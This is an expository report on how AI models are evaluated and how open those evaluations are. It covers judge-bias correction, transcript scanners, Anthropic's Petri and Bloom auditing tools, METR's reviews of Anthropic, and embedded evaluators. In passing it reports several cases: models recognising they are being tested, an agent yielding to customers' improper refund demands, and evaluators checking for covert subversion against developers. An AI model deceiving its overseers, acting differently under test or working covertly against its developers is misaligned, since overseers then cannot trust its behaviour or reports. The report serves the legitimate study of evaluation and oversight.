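The 400 human grades alone would give a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36 / 400), or 2.4 points. Matching the precision of the corrected estimate without a judge would take about 880 human grades. Without the correction, the judge would give 70%, which is wrong despite a standard error of only 0.5 points.

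Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample. Having the judge grade another 10,000 responses would leave the standard error at about 1.6 points, while 400 more human grades would lower it to 1.2.

The saving depends on how good the judge is. The judge in *LexRubric* disagreed with people on about 21% of individual criteria. If this judge disagreed with people on 21% of responses and had the same 6-point bias, the standard error would be 2.3 points, hardly better than with the human grades alone. If it disagreed on more than about 23%, this simple version of the method would be less precise than using only the human grades.

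The correction also assumes that the human-graded sample is random. If people graded only short responses, and most of the judge's wrong passes were on long ones, the sample might show a bias of 2 points instead of 6. The corrected estimate would then be 68%, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake. The human grades must also be accurate, because the method treats them as the truth.

Each model being compared needs its own sample of hand-graded answers, because the judge may treat the models differently. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates this with a constructed example. A student tests whether a plain-writing mode improves a chatbot's answers. The mode shortens the answers, but the judge rewards length, so the two versions appear equally good. After the student hand-grades 15 random answers from each version and uses those grades to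 correct the judge's scores, the result shows that the mode helps.

### Searching transcripts

Even a correct mark can mislead if an agent passed by finding the answer online or failed because a tool was broken. To find such problems without reading every transcript, evaluators use scanners, which are programs or models that search transcripts for a particular behaviour.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and other organisations set out a procedure in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The evaluator defines the purpose, organises the transcripts, reads some of them, narrows the question, builds a scanner, validates it against human labels and only then uses the results.

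In one example, models scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The researchers read some of the failed attempts and found that models sometimes refused to take key steps. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only a few cases, because models refuse in many ways. The researchers then had a model sort whole transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect avoidance and persistent refusal. At first, this model sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified its instructions.

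On 400 transcripts labelled by a researcher, the scanner chose the right category 99.0% of the time. Its F1 score for detecting refusals, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, was 0.998 out of 1. These figures may slightly overstate the scanner's accuracy, because the team broadened one category after reviewing the results and then checked the new version on the same transcripts. Explicit refusals are also fairly easy to recognise, and Dubois and colleagues warn that scanners can be less reliable for subtler behaviour. They recommend validating a scanner again whenever the underlying model changes.

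Kirgis and colleagues used transcripts to look for faulty tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then used two model judges to review the transcripts and the official answers, and checked each task by hand.

Twenty-five of the 50 tasks had faults. Nine had official answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. On average, agents solved 40.0% of the other 25 tasks five times in a row, compared with 20.8% of the full set, which implies a rate of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Because the search for faults started from suspicious failures, it was less likely to find tasks that agents passed too easily, so the corrected score may be somewhat too high.

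Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the transcripts also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when a simulated customer pushed for a refund or upgrade that the policy didn't allow.

Critics object that this only shifts the problem, since someone now has to evaluate the scanner. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. Their reply is convincing for refusals and copied answers, but less so for subtle deception. In either case, evaluators have to check the scanner against human labels to determine whether it works.

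The workload for human reviewers depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts involve cheating, and a scanner catches 95% of those cases while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It flags 95 real cases and 198 false ones. About two-thirds of the flags are wrong, but reviewers have to read only 293 transcripts to remove them. Finding the five missed cases is much harder, because they are among the 9,707 transcripts that the scanner didn't flag.

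### When a model also writes the test

Anthropic's tools Petri and Bloom automate the test scenarios as well as the scoring. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a person writes a short "seed instruction" describing a situation. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools, and a judge model scores the resulting conversation for behaviour such as deception. People review the most worrying transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

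Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes meant to make the scenarios more realistic, so that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. The team rewrote the seed instructions and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo anything implausible. Together, the changes reduced how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. The team worked from cases in which models said they were being tested, so the effect on awareness that models don't express is unknown.

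As a side effect of the added realism, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the temptations had become less obvious and the models missed them. A lower rate of bad behaviour could therefore mean the test had become weaker.

Petri 2.0 divides auditing and scoring among models from different developers. Two auditors run each of 181 seed instructions, and three judges score each conversation, which gives 1,086 scores per model. Using three judges reduces dependence on any one of them, but Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute rates depend on which situations the seed instructions cover.

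Bloom measures a behaviour that a researcher has already chosen. One model works out what the behaviour involves, writes scenarios and runs them, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. In one of their two main validation tests, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) instructed models to show ten unusual traits and checked whether Bloom could tell them from the ordinary versions. It could for nine of the traits, but not for self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often.

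The team also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the results with those of 11 model judges. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The team had also refined its prompts partly by studying Claude judges' mistakes.

These checks show that Bloom can detect strong, deliberate traits, but they provide less evidence about rare or subtle ones. The results also depend on which model runs the scenarios. In a test of a model altered to become increasingly peppy, its scores differed from the ordinary model's by about 1 point when GPT-5 ran the scenarios and by about 6 points when other models did. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend always publishing the full configuration with a Bloom score.

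### Judges that change or disappear

Publishing the configuration isn't enough if the judge is no longer available. Many judges are proprietary models that run only on a company's servers, and the company can alter or withdraw them. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of compressed models, had a Gemini judge regrade 150 answers a day after it first graded them. Of the 75 answers it had originally labelled as endorsing a biased statement, the judge moved 24 to another category, although the researchers had changed nothing. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a provider cut off access to one judge after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones.

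Keeping the same version doesn't guarantee identical verdicts either. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each with the temperature at zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Most of this noise averages out over a benchmark, and the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the same top models every time.

Replacing the judge matters more. On the same benchmark, Gemini and the two Claude Sonnet judges ranked roughly 18 to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders, although some answers had been cut short, which affects these figures. Evaluators therefore can't simply add a new judge's scores to a series graded by an old one.

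Evaluators who use an open model as the judge and keep a copy can continue using it even if its developer withdraws it. The loss in quality may be small. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was as accurate as GPT-5 at checking simple instructions (91%), but less accurate at judging code (91% against 97%). An open judge can still give slightly different marks on different hardware.

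Evaluators who need a proprietary judge can keep a fixed set of responses and have the judge regrade them regularly to detect changes in its grading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends doing this before a new judge grades anything important. If all the marks have shifted by a similar amount, evaluators can adjust them. If the ranking of the responses has changed, the old responses need regrading, and if the new judge can no longer tell good responses from bad ones, evaluators shouldn't use it.

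The objection is strongest when a judge's marks are the only evidence for a score. If the evaluator has kept the responses and a random sample of human grades, a later judge can grade the same responses, and the human grades can be used to correct that judge's bias. In the earlier example, if a replacement judge passed 66% of the 10,000 responses and its pass rate on the 400 human-graded responses was 2 points too high, the corrected score would again be 64%. This only partly solves the problem for Petri and Bloom, because a new judge can rescore their saved conversations, but nobody can put a new model through the same test if the auditor has been withdrawn.

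## What transparency about an evaluation consists of

An evaluator who has saved a model's responses can have them graded again after the original judge disappears. Anyone else who doubts the score needs the same records. Openness about an evaluation has three parts:

- **Disclosure** means that the evaluators state what they did and what they found.
- **Reproducibility** means that someone else can run the evaluation again.
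- **Verification** means that someone else has checked the claim.

An evaluation can be transparent in some respects and not in others. A company can describe an internal test in detail without releasing it, a practice that *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* criticises. Readers then know what the company did but cannot verify the score.

During the confusion over MMLU in 2023, anyone could rerun the leaderboard's public code, but nobody had explained how it differed from the original code.

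A reviewer with private access can verify a claim even when the public cannot see the evidence or repeat the work. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, and METR found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no", a mistake that is hard to catch without the individual answers.

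METR considered the evidence in the report inadequate but agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A statement that an outsider has "verified" a claim can therefore mean either that the claim is probably true or that the published evidence supports it.

A test can also be public and repeatable even if no one has checked it properly. Anyone could read and run the airline tasks of τ-bench, but researchers who reviewed them found that half were faulty.

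### Openness about the model, and openness to whom

Openness about a model is separate from openness about its evaluation. A developer may let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but say little about how it got the model's benchmark scores. OpenAI has not released GPT-5's weights, but anyone can read GPT-5's answers on MathArena. Open weights still make an evaluation easier to reproduce, because outsiders can keep a copy of the exact model.

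Disclosure also depends on the audience. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

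The public wording was accurate, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An evaluator chosen by a company can correct the public record only as far as its agreement with the company lets it publish. A regulator may be able to demand more information and act on it, and transparency laws can direct some disclosures only to officials. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government's ISED accepts that disclosure norms will differ between developers, third parties, government agencies and independent researchers because their positions and interests differ.

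### The best of ten variants

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the platform had an undisclosed policy of letting a small group of developers test several variants of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period the paper covers. Readers of the leaderboard couldn't tell whether a model had been entered once or was the best of many variants.

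Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, each with a true score of 70% and a standard error of 2 points, and publishes only the best score. If each variant has a chance F of scoring below some level, the chance that all ten do is F¹⁰. That chance is one half when F is 0.933, which on a bell curve is 1.5 standard errors, or 3 points, above the true score. The average best score is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard errors or 3.1 points above the true score. The developer will typically publish about 73% for a 70% model.

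| Equally good variants tested | Expected inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

Most of the inflation in the best score comes from the first few variants. The usual confidence interval does not account for this inflation, because it is valid only for a score that was not chosen for being high. With ten variants, the best score lies more than 1.96 standard errors above the truth 22% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single variant.

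In simulations, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found a larger effect on Chatbot Arena's own scale. Testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points, and a lead of that size means winning about 64% of votes. Chance alone would produce this gain only if each variant's score had a standard error of about 65 points, as it would after roughly 30 votes. The simulated variants therefore probably differed in quality too, and the part of the gain due to those differences is real if the developer releases the winning variant. The paper also reports large gains from entering a limited number of private variants on the live leaderboard.

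The platform's operators replied in 2025 that they invited every developer to submit models, and that it wasn't unfair to the others if one chose to run more tests. This answers the complaint about access better than the one about inflated scores. If every developer tested ten variants, all the scores would be too high, and readers still couldn't compare them with older ones.

Private testing has a legitimate use because developers have to choose between variants. The platform could continue to allow it and publish the number of variants tested next to each score, so readers could estimate how much the selection inflated the score. It could also discard the votes used to choose the winner and collect new ones for it. In the example, the score would then fall back to about 70% on average.

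The same problem can affect written reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR, assesses another part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication and to redact any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers who see only published reviews can't tell how many a company has blocked.

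### A conclusion without most of its evidence

In METR's larger study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR used this protection to report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers.

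Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

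METR published an estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. All of these are above 1, so even a reader who gives METR's private evidence no weight can conclude that some acceleration is likely, though a factor of exactly 2 is much less certain.

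The public evidence is weaker on what caused the acceleration and on what happens next. Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so readers must rely mostly on METR's judgment on these questions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among METR's central conclusions that it observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration.

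The value of that judgment depends partly on how clear the evidence was. If a log shows that a model passed 40 tests out of 50, readers need only trust METR to copy the numbers honestly. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have read it differently.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust them on difficult scientific judgments. Cotra says evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own views. This would also help readers tell a competent evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

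Readers also have to consider the evaluator's incentives. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, misses these pressures because its employment check doesn't cover pending job offers and it can't stop a company from using future access to put pressure on evaluators. Disclosure lets readers allow for such conflicts, but they can't calculate how much to allow.

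### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's staff at Anthropic were *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work within a company and use its internal systems. In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving such evaluators employee-like access to their model training, testing and deployment.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside evaluators want access to more than the finished model. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, but a model can cause harm inside the company long before then. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a finished model may detect that it is being tested.

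Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding evaluators in a company may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that evaluators organise their work around a developer's safety claims, try to verify or falsify each one, and report the results publicly. This resembles independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

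OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess in its part of the work:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
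4. Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

These claims are more useful than a general assurance that a model is safe because they are specific enough to be proved wrong. Cotra objects that most of what companies currently say about losing control of AI is too vague to verify in this way, and that their claims don't cover all the important questions. Cotra would have outsiders investigate those questions directly, including any that the companies make no claims about.

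Mowshowitz thinks the agreements fall short of the September commitments, and the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* support this view. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. The table compares the pilot's terms with those in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations.

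| | AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | Findings and evidence | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Through a time-limited process, and only to protect listed interests such as privacy and security | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
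| Company's board | Prompt, unfiltered communication | A board committee receives the full report |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |

Transluce states that its access is not "employee-like". It will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar reporting rights, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Apollo may soon need these rights because, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), it says that OpenAI narrowed the project, which could prevent a definite finding.

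Even full access would not guarantee useful evidence. When METR reviewed the February risk report, it had non-public material about Anthropic's staff survey, but the survey was small and its questions were too coarse, so it provided little evidence about risk however closely METR examined it. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, asks how to make the results of the promised access useful.

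The claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use is harder to verify, although a single confirmed attempt would disprove it. Suppose evaluators have access to all one million of a company's internal transcripts and read a random 3,000 without finding an attempt. If they would recognise every attempt they read, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 attempts. They could not calculate this limit if the company had chosen the 3,000 transcripts.

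### What companies have reason to withhold

Anthropic's argument for its redactions has some merit. A detailed account of what has sped up its research could help competitors speed up theirs, and anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast has reason to want that account kept private. The argument is weaker for safety methods. Cotra wants companies to publish how they train and monitor their models because competitors learn about each other's work mostly through public documents and need enough detail to try the methods themselves.

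Companies also have to protect customers' data, and a precise description of gaps in their security could help an attacker. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows redactions for both reasons. Staff also have to supervise outside assessments, and a long one can delay a release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of the companies themselves, supports third-party assessments as a way to build confidence in safety claims, but only "where appropriate".

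Some restrictions can protect accuracy as well as secrecy. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents an offhand remark from being published as a finding. It also gives OpenAI some control over whether inconvenient testimony is published, although Apollo can report that the company declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

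These reasons justify withholding particular facts, but they give much less support for hiding that something is missing, because a competitor learns little from being told that a redaction affected a conclusion. For example, halfway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic may have had a commercial reason, and METR had not yet reached a conclusion about the division. Because METR could report the change, readers know that nobody has verified the division.

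The case for secrecy also weakens with time. An estimate of algorithmic progress in 2026 will probably be of little use to a competitor a few years later. If Anthropic released the redacted evidence at that point, other researchers could check whether METR had interpreted it correctly.

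## How transparency is scored: indexes and audits of reporting

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on one set of questions. Nobody can spend that long on every developer or every published score, so researchers measure openness across the field by listing things that ought to be public and counting how many are. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies this way. The Evaluation Cards audit of June 2026 covers about 100,000 published results, and a small audit from May 2026 covers the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks.

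### How the Index turns disclosures into a score

A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere launched the Index in October 2023 to score the companies that build them. The third edition came out in December 2025, and no newer one had appeared by early December 2026. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how they produced it:

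1. They chose 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about what a company has made public. Thirty-four concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release.
2. For each indicator, they wrote a rule on what earns the point and gave an example of a good answer.
3. They asked 23 companies for a report that answers all 100 questions about their flagship model. Seven agreed. For six others, the team searched public documents itself.
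4. Two team members independently gave each company a 0 or a 1 on each indicator, then settled their differences by discussion.
5. Each company saw its draft scores and could correct them or disclose more.
6. The team added up the points, one per indicator.

One indicator covers whether a company tests its model's risks before release and publishes the results at release. IBM earned the point with a report that listed its Granite model's scores on seven kinds of harm, from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception. A separate indicator covers whether outsiders could rerun those tests, which requires the company to publish its code and prompts.

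The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 marks. Because most of the draft marks were zeros, the scorers would have agreed on about 57% by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.75. The response round raised scores by 9.7 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19, so companies that reply have a clear advantage.

Searching for evidence is also error-prone. For the six companies that didn't write reports, the team ran an AI agent alongside its own search. On average, for each company, the agent found material that people had missed for 13 indicators and missed material that people had found for 8. The 2023 edition relied on human searches, so some of its scores may have been too low, although companies had a chance to object.

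In 2025, the 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

### What companies disclose about their tests

Only nine of the 100 indicators ask directly about evaluations:

| What the company has to disclose | Companies with the point, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning the capability tests | 2 |
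| Overlap between training data and test items | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning the risk tests | 1 |
| Outsiders who tested the model before release | 2 |
| Outsiders under contract to test its risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safety measures work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning the tests of safety measures | 0 |

(The figure for outsiders who tested before release follows by subtraction from the companies' totals on risk.)

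The companies earned 29 of the 117 available points, or 25%, compared with 41% on the whole Index. Twelve of those points came from publishing capability results, which also help sell the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish less about risks because the results could expose them to lawsuits.

The zero for overlap with training data is a serious gap. Without that information, a reader can't tell how much contamination has raised a score, and outsiders can rarely measure the overlap themselves because most companies don't release their training data.

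### Why the yearly averages are hard to compare

The average score rose from 37 to 58 and then fell to about 41, but each edition differed from the one before:

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Source of evidence | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Team's own search | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | Reports by all 14 companies | 58 | 85 |
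| December 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | Reports by 7 companies, team's search for 6 | 41 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the same questions but changed how the team collected the answers. Companies could now publish previously undisclosed facts in their reports, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. The public gained that information, but much of the 21-point rise happened because the team asked for it, so it isn't evidence that companies were becoming more open on their own.

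The average score fell 17 points in 2025, mostly because the list of companies changed. The nine companies in both editions saw their scores fall by only 5 or 6 points on average, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5, while the five companies that left had averaged more than 60 in 2024.

Even the smaller fall may not mean that the nine companies disclosed less, because the indicators changed. Only 9 stayed exactly the same, while 36 are altered versions of old ones and 55 are new. Several became stricter. For example, a vague description of what a model could do used to earn a point, but a company now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. A company that repeated its 2024 disclosures word for word could therefore lose points.

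Who writes the report also matters. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official page, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to write their own, but only 30% did in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those that left it to the index team. Part of this gap is because less open companies are less likely to take part. But the averages were much closer, at 4.6 and 3.5 points out of 6, on six indicators that depend on public information, such as published terms of use. Mistral and Anthropic wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain some of the points they lost.

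Comparing a company's answers to the same question gives better evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Neither company answered the same question in 2025. However, the average score of the six companies included in all three editions rose from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, although Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places among the six to the bottom two.

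### Evaluation Cards: finding out which score is which

A company can earn the Index's point for publishing capability results while omitting information readers need to interpret any one of them. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, has built a system that examines individual results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and reports the findings.

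The researchers reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations, and interviewed 12 people who run evaluations or use the results. They used these to list what a report should contain. Their software checks public results against the items on the list that are likely to leave a published record. Most of the results come from Every Eval Ever, a shared database. On June 4, 2026, the software covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results from 30 organisations.

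The software first has to establish what each score refers to. Suppose a reader sees that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a name that several related tests share. Evaluation Cards locates the score by a path with five levels:

| Level | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
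| Benchmark | One dataset with its scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

So the 99.4% applies to one part of one version of MATH. Some benchmarks don't belong to a composite, so their paths skip that level.

The software must also match different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". The team checked 200 names each of models, metrics and benchmarks by hand. The software had correctly identified 98.3% of the models, 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks.

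### The four signals

The software then computes four signals, each of which answers a question that came up in the interviews.

- *Reproducibility*: could someone rerun this test? The software checks whether the record gives the temperature and the maximum length of a response. For agents, it also looks for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. One missing setting is enough for a warning.
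- *Completeness*: how well documented is the benchmark? The score is the average over 28 fields, including the benchmark's goals, intended uses and known limitations. A field with four parts, two of them filled in, counts as half.
- *Provenance*: who reported the result? The software shows whether it came from the developer, an outsider or both, and lists risks associated with the benchmark.
- *Comparability*: do different reports agree? The software subtracts the lowest score from the highest and divides by the metric's full range. It gives a warning if the result is above 5%, whether the scores come from different organisations or from one organisation's different setups.

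GPT-5's page illustrates all four. It has 213 results on 118 benchmarks, and 202 of the results are missing the temperature, the maximum length or both. Completeness averages 93% for benchmarks that have a descriptive card in the system and 11% for those that don't. Developers' own reports are the source of 27 results. The page carries a warning about MATH-500 because the scores reported by three organisations range from 84.7% to 98.9%, a difference of 14.2 percentage points.

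Readers can choose between a research version of a page, which lists the missing settings, and a summary version for non-specialists, which states that nobody has documented how the evaluator prompted the model.

### What the audit found

Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 48,698 (96.5%) carry the reproducibility warning because they lack at least one of the basic settings. The maximum length is missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No result from an agent benchmark includes the evaluation plan or the limits. The database has results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. In these pairs, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers filled in none.

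"Missing" here means missing from the database. If a developer gives the temperature in the appendix of a model report and nobody has entered it, the result still gets a warning. The 96.5% is therefore an upper limit on how many results lack a public record of these settings. More results than that could be hard to rerun, because rerunning a test takes far more than these two settings. For example, neither setting would have explained the 15-point gap between LLaMA-65B's scores on MMLU, which came from different ways of reading off the answer.

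The median benchmark has a completeness score of 10.7%, or 3 of 28 fields. This is weaker evidence about benchmark designers than it looks, because many of the fields come from descriptive cards that another program writes from a benchmark's paper and web pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a card. Judging by GPT-5's page, a benchmark scores about 93% with a card and 11% without one. If the program wrote similar cards for another 107 benchmarks, more than half would have one, and the median would rise to around 93% even if designers published nothing new.

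Reuel and colleagues write that the gaps they found come from the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is reasonable for the missing settings, but median completeness depends heavily on how many cards exist. Every benchmark also lacks a link to a plan published before the test and a note on whether the benchmark is still maintained, so even the best-documented one fills at most 26 of the 28 fields.

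Third, the audit found that 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs have results from only one source. That source is often a third party. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 95.5% of the 401 models have only third-party results. Developers are the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. A single third-party result may be sound, but there is no second score to check it against.

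When more than one organisation reports a score, the scores often differ. The audit found 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the range. Among all of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, the share is only 7.2%, presumably because most of those pairs had no matching metric to compare.

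Differences in setup explain part of the disagreement, since changing the prompt or scaffold can easily move a score by more than 5 points. Some of it may be chance, because the audit applies the same threshold to every benchmark regardless of size, and on a 30-problem test a difference of two problems is 6.7 points. Some of the comparisons probably also treat different models as the same one. The largest gap that Reuel and colleagues mention on MMLU-Pro is for Llama 3.2, with 20.9% from one organisation and 61.8% from another. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so these may well be scores for different models.

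### Twelve benchmark papers read by hand

A person can find details in an appendix that are missing from a database, but can cover far fewer cases. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still didn't know which to cite.

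They drew up five fields and scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on each, using the paper and its public code. The table shows the marks for the original SWE-bench paper and for AgentBench, a benchmark that tests agents in eight environments:

| Field | What it asks for | SWE-bench | AgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Exact version of the benchmark and grader, and which items | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harness | Scaffold, tools, stopping rule and exact software environment | 0 | 0.5 |
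| Inference settings | How the model ran, including the number of attempts per task | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0 | 0 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each kind, linked to tasks | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and AgentBench scored the highest of them. Four older papers on question-answering and coding tests (HumanEval, MMLU, GSM8K and MBPP) averaged 0.66. The harness field doesn't apply to the older tests, so their averages leave it out.

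None of the agent papers reported what it cost to run the models or fully identified the software environment. Several gave only a version label, which the maintainers can later attach to different contents, so someone who follows the same instructions a year later may unknowingly get a different environment.

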